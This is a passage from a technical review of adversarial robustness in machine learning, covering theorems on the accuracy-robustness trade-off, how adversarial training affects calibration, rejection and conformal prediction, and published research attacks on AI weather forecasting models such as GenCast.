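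Photographs contain non-robust features and networks use them, but this doesn't prove that networks need them to be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which ordinary training finds a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists. Some attacks don't use non-robust features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit one particular network's blind spots, and removing these bugs need not reduce accuracy.

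In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and each feature slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

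Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could only measure superposition indirectly, by how well a second network could separate the internal signals into features. The separation worked better for the more robust versions. A multi-step attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

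They argue that if superposition is the main cause, the trade-off is unavoidable, because a robust network has to give up the extra capacity that superposition provides. But they could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too. The argument also applies only to networks of a fixed size, since a larger network could store the same features with less overlap.

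### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, answered Tsipras and colleagues directly. They call classes r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance is the largest difference in any one pixel value. For two classes, "+" and "−", they define

$$f(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the "−" class} \;-\; \text{distance from } x \text{ to the "+" class}}{2r}$$

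and answer "+" when f(x) is positive. Moving a picture by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. A picture in the "+" class is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so f is at least 1 there. To bring it down to zero, the attacker has to move the picture by at least r. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate, and it is perfectly robust against any smaller change.

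In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, so r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget of 0.031. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps in three other collections, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. They conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

The theorem is correct, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because data from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples from the version above, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attacker's budget. The examples lie far apart because there are 10,000 noisy features, yet the classes overlap, and no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their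 measurements do not prove anything about the whole distribution. Their formula also requires the distance to every *possible* member of a class, which nobody can compute from a training set.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler argument that photographs are different. The budget is meant to keep changes invisible to people, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had already responded to this kind of argument by pointing out that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks also use patterns that people cannot see. If so, human performance shows that a robust classifier can be accurate, but not that it can match the best ordinary network.

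### Too little data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, adversarial training may not find one that works on new pictures. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does find one for the training pictures. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training pictures correctly and 93.5% under attack, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of test pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new pictures. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to stop it memorising, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one TRADES network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack.

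Raghunathan and colleagues showed how limited data can produce a trade-off even when the altered training examples all have correct answers. Take a linear problem with three inputs and true weights of 1, 0 and 1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which reveals the third weight. Many weights would fit it, and the learner chooses the smallest, so it sets the first two to 0. Now add the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is 1. The learner now knows that the first two weights add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 for each. That improves the first weight but spoils the second, which was right before. If the first two inputs are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to

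$$0.5^2 \times 1 + 0.5^2 \times 10 = 2.75$$

With enough varied examples, the learner would find all three weights and the error would disappear.

This explanation predicts that the loss of clean accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had seen nearly the opposite, most clearly on handwritten digits. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training examples and reduced it with many. Extrapolating either trend to unlimited data is therefore risky.

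A learner still needs data to find a robust classifier when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in which any line between two classes is perfectly accurate, but only one is as robust as possible. To find that line, the learner needs examples close to the edges of both classes.

Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, which uses unlabelled data. An ordinary model labels extra inputs, and the robust model learns both to match those labels and to resist attacks. They proved that, in linear regression without noise, this method gives the best possible robust error and never raises the clean error above that of ordinary training. The proof assumes that the attacker's changes never alter the correct answer and that some linear model is perfect both with and without an attack. The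 second assumption fails in the problem that has one strong feature and many weak ones. On CIFAR-10, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy compared with plain adversarial training.

### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small to be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where d is the number of inputs. For n training examples and k parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least about

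$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{k}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 input values each (d), so n × d is about 154 million. If we ignore constants, a network with that many parameters could have a Lipschitz constant of about 1, while one with 1.5 million parameters could not get below about 10.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions, such as the normal distribution, that makes any smooth function take nearly the same value on most inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match the random noise in n labels, with a probability of roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with k parameters can represent roughly exp(k) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if k is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the formula.

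*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) explains that "fitting" here means getting the training loss below that of the best possible prediction from the inputs, so the model must have memorised some noise. The paper extends the law to other losses, but the law does not apply to a model that stops training before it memorises noise. The law also gives only a minimum size. A network that meets it may still be fragile, and in Tsipras and colleagues' problem no number of parameters would help.

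Without isoperimetry, the requirement may be much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that about n parameters may be enough for general data. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which surveys extensions of the law, gives a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for general distributions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1.004, which is almost no constraint. How large a network needs to be therefore depends on how closely photographs follow isoperimetry.

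### A different definition of robustness

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes part of the trade-off to how researchers define robust error. The usual definition requires the model to predict the original label for every input within the attacker's budget, but the true probabilities may change within that budget. Suppose a blurred picture is a cat with probability 0.8, and slightly different pictures are cats with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. A model that outputs these probabilities does not minimise the usual robust error, because the attacker can choose the picture with the lowest probability for the label. Training therefore moves the model away from the true probabilities. The paper's alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the prediction for each altered picture with the true probabilities for that same picture,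 so a model that outputs the true probabilities is optimal.

When the true probabilities are constant within the attacker's budget, as they should be for invisible changes to a clear photograph, they are optimal under both definitions. The definitions differ when an attacker can change which label the evidence supports. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the features after the attack really are typical of the opposite label, so SCORE would count the averaging classifier's new answer as correct. This removes the conflict, but the attacker has still caused a "+" input to be classified as "−". SCORE is therefore a better target for getting accurate probabilities than for security.

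Labels should not be dropped entirely. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent, though its accuracy may be no better than guessing.

### Two theorems from October 2026

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer reads some labelled examples and then classifies a new input without changing its parameters. Each class follows a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance, and the attacker can move an input by a limited distance, less than the length of μ. Kumano proved that even with unlimited training tasks and examples, the adversarially trained transformer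 has lower clean accuracy than the best classifier, unless the data have the same variance in every direction that helps to tell the classes apart.

An example with two independent features shows why. The classifier with the best clean accuracy weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The classifier with the best robust accuracy uses the mean divided by (variance + τ), where τ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose the first feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second feature is small but precise, so the classifier with the best clean accuracy gives it 20 times the weight of the first. With a budget of about 0.2, τ is 0.1, and the classifier with the best robust accuracy gives the second feature only twice the weight of the first.

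| | Weights for clean accuracy | Weights for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 66.1% | 82.3% |

If both variances were equal, adding τ would shrink both weights in the same proportion, and no answer would change. Kumano also trained standard six-layer transformers on two-class problems from real photographs, a case the theorem does not cover. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%.

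Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit in the other direction. They compared the region where the most robust classifier outputs "+" with the region where the most accurate one does. At any point within a bounded area, the two regions are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth.

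To see where the square root comes from, suppose the robust "+" region extends a distance D too far. Cutting a ball with a radius of about D/2 out of the excess removes errors, because "−" examples outnumber "+" examples there by a margin proportional to D. But it also creates new boundary for the attacker to exploit, which adds errors of about ε/D relative to the size of the ball. If D were much greater than ε/D, the cut would reduce errors overall, and the classifier would not have been the most robust one. So D is at most of order √ε. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size fits, so the added errors are only of order ε relative to its size, and D is at most of order ε too.

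The loss of clean accuracy is even smaller. Close to the boundary, even the best classifier is wrong nearly half the time, so moving the boundary by D adds errors only of order D², which is of order ε or ε². Kumano's loss behaves the same way. In the two-feature example, cutting the budget to a tenth reduces the loss from about 7 percentage points to less than 0.01. The two theorems are therefore compatible, because there is a loss at any fixed budget but it approaches zero as the budget does.

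The earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and argue that flexible ones can do better. The new bound does not apply to that theorem because the strong feature in its data takes only two values, while Morris and colleagues assume that the data have a continuous density. They also assume that one class becomes steadily more common relative to the other with distance from the boundary.

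The bound is weak for images. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and multiplying that by a budget of 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, gives about 96. The bound is therefore informative only if the remaining constants are very small. The version for finite data requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is 10¹⁵ for only ten inputs and a budget of 0.1.

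## What adversarial training does to a model's confidence

Adversarial training usually makes image networks less confident, as smoothing a model is often said to do. This lower confidence can improve or worsen calibration.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and gets 80 right. Confidence of 90% on every prediction would be 10 points too high, and 60% would be 20 points too low. Lowering the model's confidence from 90% to 60% would end its over-confidence but double its calibration error.

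The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If the model's confidence is 90% for 50 predictions and 60% for the other 50, and it gets 40 right in each group, the gaps are 10 and 20 points and the ECE is 15. The ECE does not distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence, so Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) also average the signed gaps in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. In the example the signed error is +5, which means the model is slightly under-confident overall, although this average understates the gap in each group.

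### Less over-confident, but often worse calibrated

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with networks of the same architectures that they trained without attacks or extra data. The robust networks were consistently less over-confident, even on unaltered pictures. But Grabinski and colleagues define over-confidence as the average confidence in wrong answers, so a model whose confidence is always 60% counts as less over-confident than one whose confidence is always 90%, even if both are right 80% of the time.

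Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on CIFAR-10 of 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The 0.67 cannot be the usual ECE. Most of the ordinary networks get about 95% of the pictures right, and since confidence cannot exceed 100%, such a network can be over-confident by at most about 5 points on average. The paper's formula includes an exponent that, when large, makes the result depend mostly on the worst-calibrated predictions, which may explain the figure. They add that robust networks are not always better calibrated on unaltered pictures.

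Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks and found that they are usually under-confident. On unaltered pictures, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 7 of the 8 ImageNet networks were under-confident, and the two exceptions were over-confident by only one point. The signed error averaged 19 points of under-confidence on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 network classified 92% of the pictures correctly with an average confidence of about 60%. In this collection, adversarial training typically replaces over-confidence of at most about 5 points with much larger under-confidence.

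On pictures spoiled by noise, blur or fog, however, adversarially trained networks are better calibrated than ordinary ones. Ordinary networks make more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones but remain confident. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports an ECE of 16.6% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on such pictures, and 10.5% and 10.8% for two adversarially trained ones. Temperature rescaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one well-chosen constant and so doesn't change its answers, lowered the latter two to 5.8% and 6.7%.

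Calibration is also different from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For one architecture, the rate on unaltered pictures was 93% for the ordinary network and 88% for the robust one. Under a white-box attack, the ordinary network's rate fell to 28%, meaning its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones, while the robust network's rate rose to 96%.

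### Why the probabilities move towards the middle

Ledda and colleagues explain the under-confidence with a two-class problem. Suppose that pictures of a certain kind belong to class A with probability z and to class B otherwise, and that an attacker can lower the probability the model gives to the correct class by β. If the model states a probability α for A, its average loss under attack is

$$-z\,\ln(\alpha-\beta)\;-\;(1-z)\,\ln(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

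which is smallest when

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z-1)$$

When answer A is correct in 90% of cases (z = 0.9) and there is no attacker, the model's expected loss is lowest if it assigns A the true probability of 90%. If an attacker can shift that probability by up to β = 0.2, the best probability to assign is 74%. It is this low because the logarithmic loss penalizes probabilities near zero very heavily. If the model assigned A 79%, the attacker could cut the probability of B from 21% to 1% in the tenth of cases where B is correct.

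This cannot be the whole explanation, because it applies only to ambiguous pictures and most CIFAR-10 pictures are clear. When the label is certain (z = 1), the second term disappears and the best confidence for the model is 100%. Accuracy under attack probably matters too. A network that trains on attacked pictures and classifies two-thirds of them correctly should learn to be about two-thirds confident. Its output changes little when the attack is removed, so it has nearly the same confidence on unaltered pictures, even though it is right on nine in ten of them. The figures partly fit this explanation. In 8 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, average confidence on unaltered pictures is within eight percentage points of accuracy under attack, but in the other seven it is 13 to 31 points higher.

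If so, calibration on ordinary inputs conflicts with calibration on attacked ones. A network that is right 92% of the time without an attack and 68% with one cannot be well calibrated on both unless its confidence falls by 24 points under attack, and smoothness limits such falls. Temperature rescaling can correct confidence on ordinary pictures, but confidence on attacked ones then becomes too high. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) try to correct confidence during training instead. They search for slightly altered inputs that expose under-confidence and train the network on these together with ordinary adversarial examples.

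Under-confidence does have one use in security, which is to help protect against attacks that raise a model's confidence without changing its answer. In a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, such an attack could keep doubtful cases from being checked, while one that lowers confidence could flood the doctor with easy cases. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) demonstrated attacks on confidence that severely damage calibration and can't be detected by monitoring accuracy alone. When Ledda and colleagues attacked their robust networks to raise confidence, only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks became over-confident, by at most 6 points. On ImageNet, half did, by 12 to 28 points.

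However, low confidence alone does not make a model secure. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) warns that a badly miscalibrated model can look robust when it is not. One of its two-class models was right about 89% of the time but had an average confidence of 50.00007%, a calibration error of 39 points.

### Low confidence as a reason to reject an input

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained a network to have low confidence on attacked pictures, so that a program can reject every picture for which the network's confidence is below a threshold. The network does not have to classify attacked pictures correctly.

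Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures with their usual labels. For the other half, the program looks for the change δ within the budget that gives the most confidence to any wrong class. It then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all classes:

$$\text{target} = \lambda \times \text{correct label} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{equal probabilities}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

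With ten classes, a change of one-twentieth of the budget lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 64%, and a change of half the budget lowers it to about 10%, the same as guessing. The network learns to assign 10% confidence even to altered pictures it could have classified correctly, so this is not calibration in the usual sense, despite the method's name.

If the budget is so large that the altered version of one picture coincides with a real picture of another class, ordinary adversarial training trains the model to be highly confident in two different labels for the same input. Stutz and colleagues' method avoids this conflict because its target at the edge of the budget gives every class equal probability, so the real picture's label determines which class the model favours.

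They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the unaltered pictures that the network classified correctly. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. The rows for attacks count only errors that pass the threshold.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (half of each batch attacked) | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
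| Unaltered pictures, after rejection | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Attack used in training (ℓ∞, 0.03) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Same attack with twice the budget | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2 attack, not used in training | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

The network kept most of its accuracy on clean inputs and resisted an unfamiliar kind of attack much better, though it did slightly worse against the familiar one.

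Later tests by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, were less favourable. They used stronger attacks and counted a rejected attack as a success for the defence. On CIFAR-10, the method's robust accuracy was 27.7%, while ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold reached 50%.

The method also rejects pictures that have hardly changed. When Chen and colleagues counted rejection as a failure for changes below one-twentieth of the budget, it failed on every test picture, compared with 50.1% for ordinary adversarial training. One-twentieth of the budget is 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 255, less than one brightness step in a normal image file. This result is unsurprising because the training target falls steeply. In a car that reads traffic signs, an attacker who can get any sign rejected has already done damage. Chen and colleagues'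 own method starts from an adversarially trained network and rejects a picture if a short attack within a small radius changes its label. It reached about 57%, but it needs ten attack steps per picture and rejects about 5% of the unaltered pictures the network gets right.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much a better rejection method could gain. Any model that correctly classifies or rejects every change up to ε can be turned into one that correctly classifies every change up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. If the original model rejects an input, the new one searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the original accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds, because the unaltered picture is within ε/2 and the original model accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within ε of the unaltered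 picture, so its label is correct.

The search is far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computation. Letting a model reject inputs therefore probably doubles, roughly, the attack budget it can withstand. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% at a budget where the theorem's equivalent for classifiers was 30%. The theorem also extends Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off to models that can reject inputs, provided the attacker has twice the budget.

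### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by giving a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, calibrated or not. Suppose there are 999 labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on. Each picture's score is one minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and the threshold for 90% is the 900th smallest score. If that is 0.70, the set for a new picture contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A picture with 50% for "cat", 32% for "dog" and 17% for "fox" gets the set {cat, dog}.

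If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. An under-confident classifier changes the threshold but not this guarantee. The guarantee holds on average over all pictures, but may not hold for each kind of picture separately.

An attacker breaks it by raising the score of the correct label above the threshold. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, restored the guarantee with randomized smoothing. They average each score over noisy copies of the picture and pass it through Φ⁻¹. A change of length ε can then raise the score by at most ε/σ, so they raise the threshold by the same amount:

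$$\text{new threshold} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{old threshold}) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

If the threshold for the averaged scores is 0.70 and ε is half of σ, the new threshold is 0.85. The set then includes every label with an average probability of at least 15%, so with the same probabilities as before, it contains "fox" as well as "cat" and "dog". The sets are larger whether or not there is an attack, and without one they contain the right answer more often than the guaranteed 90%.

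Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that this guarantee fails in practice because a program can average over only finitely many noisy copies. They repaired it by allowing for the sampling error on both sides of the formula. With 256 copies and a 0.1% risk of a larger error, the allowance is 0.116. The example threshold then rises from 0.70 to 0.92, and the second allowance brings it to 1.04. No score can exceed 1, so the set contains every label and is useless. The repaired method also gave only such sets in their experiments.

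Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores so that fewer fall just above the old threshold, and also trained networks specifically for small sets. In the best results, the sets were 4.36 times smaller than sets of every label on CIFAR-10 (about 2.3 labels out of 10), 5.46 times smaller on CIFAR-100 (about 18 out of 100) and 16.9 times smaller on ImageNet (about 59 out of 1,000). However, *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that the reshaping still returned every label for some random splits of the data. That paper's own methods also cover attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but its CIFAR-10 test used a budget of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the one on RobustBench.

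More recent work tries to avoid the extra computation that sampling requires. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single noisy copy of each input, and its prediction sets kept their coverage under CIFAR-10 attacks that caused ordinary conformal prediction to lose it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses a network with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how far an attack can move each score.

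A larger set reflects real uncertainty when the added labels could be correct given what the attacker can do. If a slightly altered image of a fox could produce these scores, the set should include "fox". But part of the growth may come only from the sampling allowance, which shrinks with more computation. Using 10,000 noisy copies instead of 256 lowers the threshold in the example from 1.04 to 0.88, close to the 0.85 needed to account for the attacker alone. The larger set also overstates uncertainty if ε is larger than any change a real attacker could make.

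A set that reliably contains the right answer may still be too vague, depending on what its user has to decide. Someone given 59 ImageNet labels that are all breeds of dog still learns that the picture shows a dog, but would learn very little from 59 unrelated labels. A doctor who sees {harmless mole, melanoma} can order a biopsy, but a set of every possible diagnosis gives her no basis for choosing what to do, although it always contains the right one. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the change that makes the set as large as possible, which can make the set useless even though it still contains the right answer.

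## Weather and power forecasts: the attacks and the defences tried

Attackers can also target models that predict quantities, such as tomorrow's wind speed or the output of a country's wind turbines. Weather models are unusually exposed because their inputs come from satellites, aircraft, ships, balloons and ground stations in many countries, and no forecasting centre controls them all. Researchers have shown that small changes to these data can make an AI model forecast a false storm or miss a real one. There is less evidence on defences, and the clearest measurements of adversarial training's drawbacks come from much smaller models that forecast wind power.

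### How an AI forecast is made

Forecasters first turn scattered measurements into a single estimate of the atmosphere on a regular grid. This step is called data assimilation. It combines the new measurements with a short forecast made from the previous estimate, and gives more weight to whichever usually has the smaller error. Suppose the short forecast puts the temperature at a grid point at 18 °C with an error variance of 1, and a nearby thermometer reads 20 °C with an error variance of 4. The best estimate gives the forecast four times the weight of the thermometer and is 18.4 °C. Someone who raises the thermometer's reading by 1 °C therefore raises the estimate by only 0.2 °C.

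Traditional weather models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from the equations of physics, while AI models learn from past estimates of the atmosphere how one state follows another. GenCast, a model from Google, takes the two latest estimates, 12 hours apart. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages until a plausible state for 12 hours later remains. It then uses that prediction as its newest input and repeats the process, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, and the spread of a set of these forecasts, called an ensemble, indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

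### A false storm from one satellite

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) attacked GenCast, then the leading AI weather model. The attacker controls one of about a hundred weather satellites, either by breaking into it or by operating it, and knows the model's public parameters. Satellites supply about 90% of the data that forecasters assimilate. A satellite in a polar orbit passes over each grid point about twice a day, so the attacker can make small changes to observations all over the globe.

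The changes to each variable must average zero, and they may increase the noise in the data by at most 0.25% of the usual error of the short forecast. This percentage seems to describe the growth of the total noise, because the detection results below make sense only on that reading. Independent errors add by their squares, so raising the total by 0.25% takes changes with a typical size of

$$\sqrt{1.0025^2 - 1} \approx 0.07$$

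or about 7% of the usual error. If the short forecast is typically wrong by 1 °C, that is 0.07 °C. The paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is misleading, since the attack changes values everywhere by a little.

The method resembles projected gradient descent, but it moves the forecast towards a target chosen by the attacker. GenCast's many rounds of noise removal make the full calculation too long, so Imgrund and colleagues used a shorter approximation.

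They picked 100 cities at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas, chose a random time in 2022 for each, and altered the data from two days before that time. They counted a forecast as extreme if it differed from the seasonal average by more than a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maxima. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks that an idealised statistical test would detect.

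| Forecast | Average noise increase needed for a false extreme | Average shift at the 0.25% limit | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed (12-hour average) | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

A wind of 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. However, the detection rates are for attacks that only just produce an extreme forecast. Attacks at the full limit, which cause the largest shifts, add more noise and would be easier to notice.

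Two older attacks on the same general type of model failed to produce forecasts of extreme wind or rain within the limit. Someone who tested GenCast with only those attacks would have wrongly concluded that its wind and rain forecasts were secure. The same mistake inflated many early results in image recognition.

Imgrund and colleagues also hid real disasters from forecasts, using data from two and a half days before each one peaked. In the altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the storm lost its rain over the sea and brought no heavy rain to the target region. They also moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Their attack on the forecast of a 2006 European heat wave lowered temperatures too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question. These are three chosen cases, so they show that an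 attack can hide an event but not how often it would succeed.

### What a real attacker would still have to do

An attacker without GenCast's parameters would have to learn by trial and error, and a model that issues a forecast every 12 hours allows only 1,000 trials in 500 days. The attacker could train a substitute on the published forecasts, but that would also be slow. Keeping the parameters secret would therefore help, though it would also stop outside researchers from checking the model.

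Forecasters also issue a new forecast every few hours, so if an attacker falsifies the data only once, the false storm will disappear from the next forecast. To keep it there, the attacker must continue tampering until people act on the forecast. This may get easier over time, because each estimate of the atmosphere carries over some of the previous one, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this.

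The biggest gap in the experiment is that it altered the assimilated data directly, whereas a real attacker would control only a satellite's raw readings, which the assimilation system checks and blends with other data. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their limit is cautious, since the average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error. That makes the amount of noise plausible, but it doesn't show that one satellite could produce the pattern of changes the attack needs. The attacker would also have to work out the changes before the other measurements arrive, and Imgrund and colleagues suggest using a forecast of the missing data. They also point out that newer AI systems may do the assimilation themselves, which would let an attacker calculate the best change to each raw measurement.

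### Attacks on other weather models

Like GenCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet can be attacked through its starting data. It had seemed robust when its developers added random noise to that data, because its average forecast hardly moved. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chose the changes deliberately instead. In one test with no limit on the changes, the model's 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the conditions at 120 hours than to the true conditions at 24 hours. A forecaster could easily spot such tampering, so the paper's method, WAAPO, can restrict the changes to one variable or one region. It also penalises abrupt jumps, which would leave a visible patch in the data. Changing only the temperature field was still enough to alter the forecast substantially.

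In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast at one place without changing it elsewhere. Their method separates the broad patterns in the data from the fine detail and puts most of the change into the detail. This better preserves the usual similarity between neighbouring places and between successive days. The changes to FourCastNet's temperature data averaged about 0.2 °C, but any single value could change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C.

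Keeping its changes inconspicuous also made FABLE less precise. On the same temperature data, a simpler attack came almost five times closer to the chosen forecast, but it made changes more than twice as large. For rainfall, FABLE came no closer to its target than random noise did. Rain was the easiest forecast to falsify in GenCast, so that finding may not hold for other models.

An attacker may want to change what people derive from a weather forecast more than the forecast itself. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) tried to redirect the tropical cyclone paths that a separate, rule-based program finds in forecasts from GraphCast, another Google model. The program is not differentiable, so the researchers trained a network to imitate it and used the imitation to design the attack. The altered forecasts matched the attacker's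 chosen paths more often than those from standard attacks, with fewer false alarms. A non-differentiable component therefore does not protect a system from attackers who can imitate that component.

### The temperature sensor in Paris

In April 2026, the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint about suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport. The readings had spiked unusually at times when people profited from weather bets on Polymarket, a prediction market. Deng and colleagues cite the case and the French authorities' investigation in a revised version of their cyclone paper, which treats the tampering as suspected rather than established.

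If someone did tamper with the sensors, the motive and the method were both simple. A bet on the temperature at an airport depends on the sensor's reading, so a cheat needs no satellite, gradients or knowledge of any forecasting model. The case is good evidence that people can profit from false weather data, but it is no evidence that anyone has attacked an AI forecast.

It also provides little evidence about how well forecasters could detect a subtle attack. Ordinary quality checks look for sudden spikes at one station by comparing each reading with earlier ones, with its neighbours and with the best available estimate. But the attack on GenCast makes changes far smaller than the normal errors in the data.

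In 2014, hackers broke into systems of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and temporarily disrupted its satellite imagery, as Arif and colleagues recount. The break-in shows that attackers can reach the systems that supply weather data, although altering the data consistently without anyone noticing is much harder than interrupting it.

### Looking for signs of tampering

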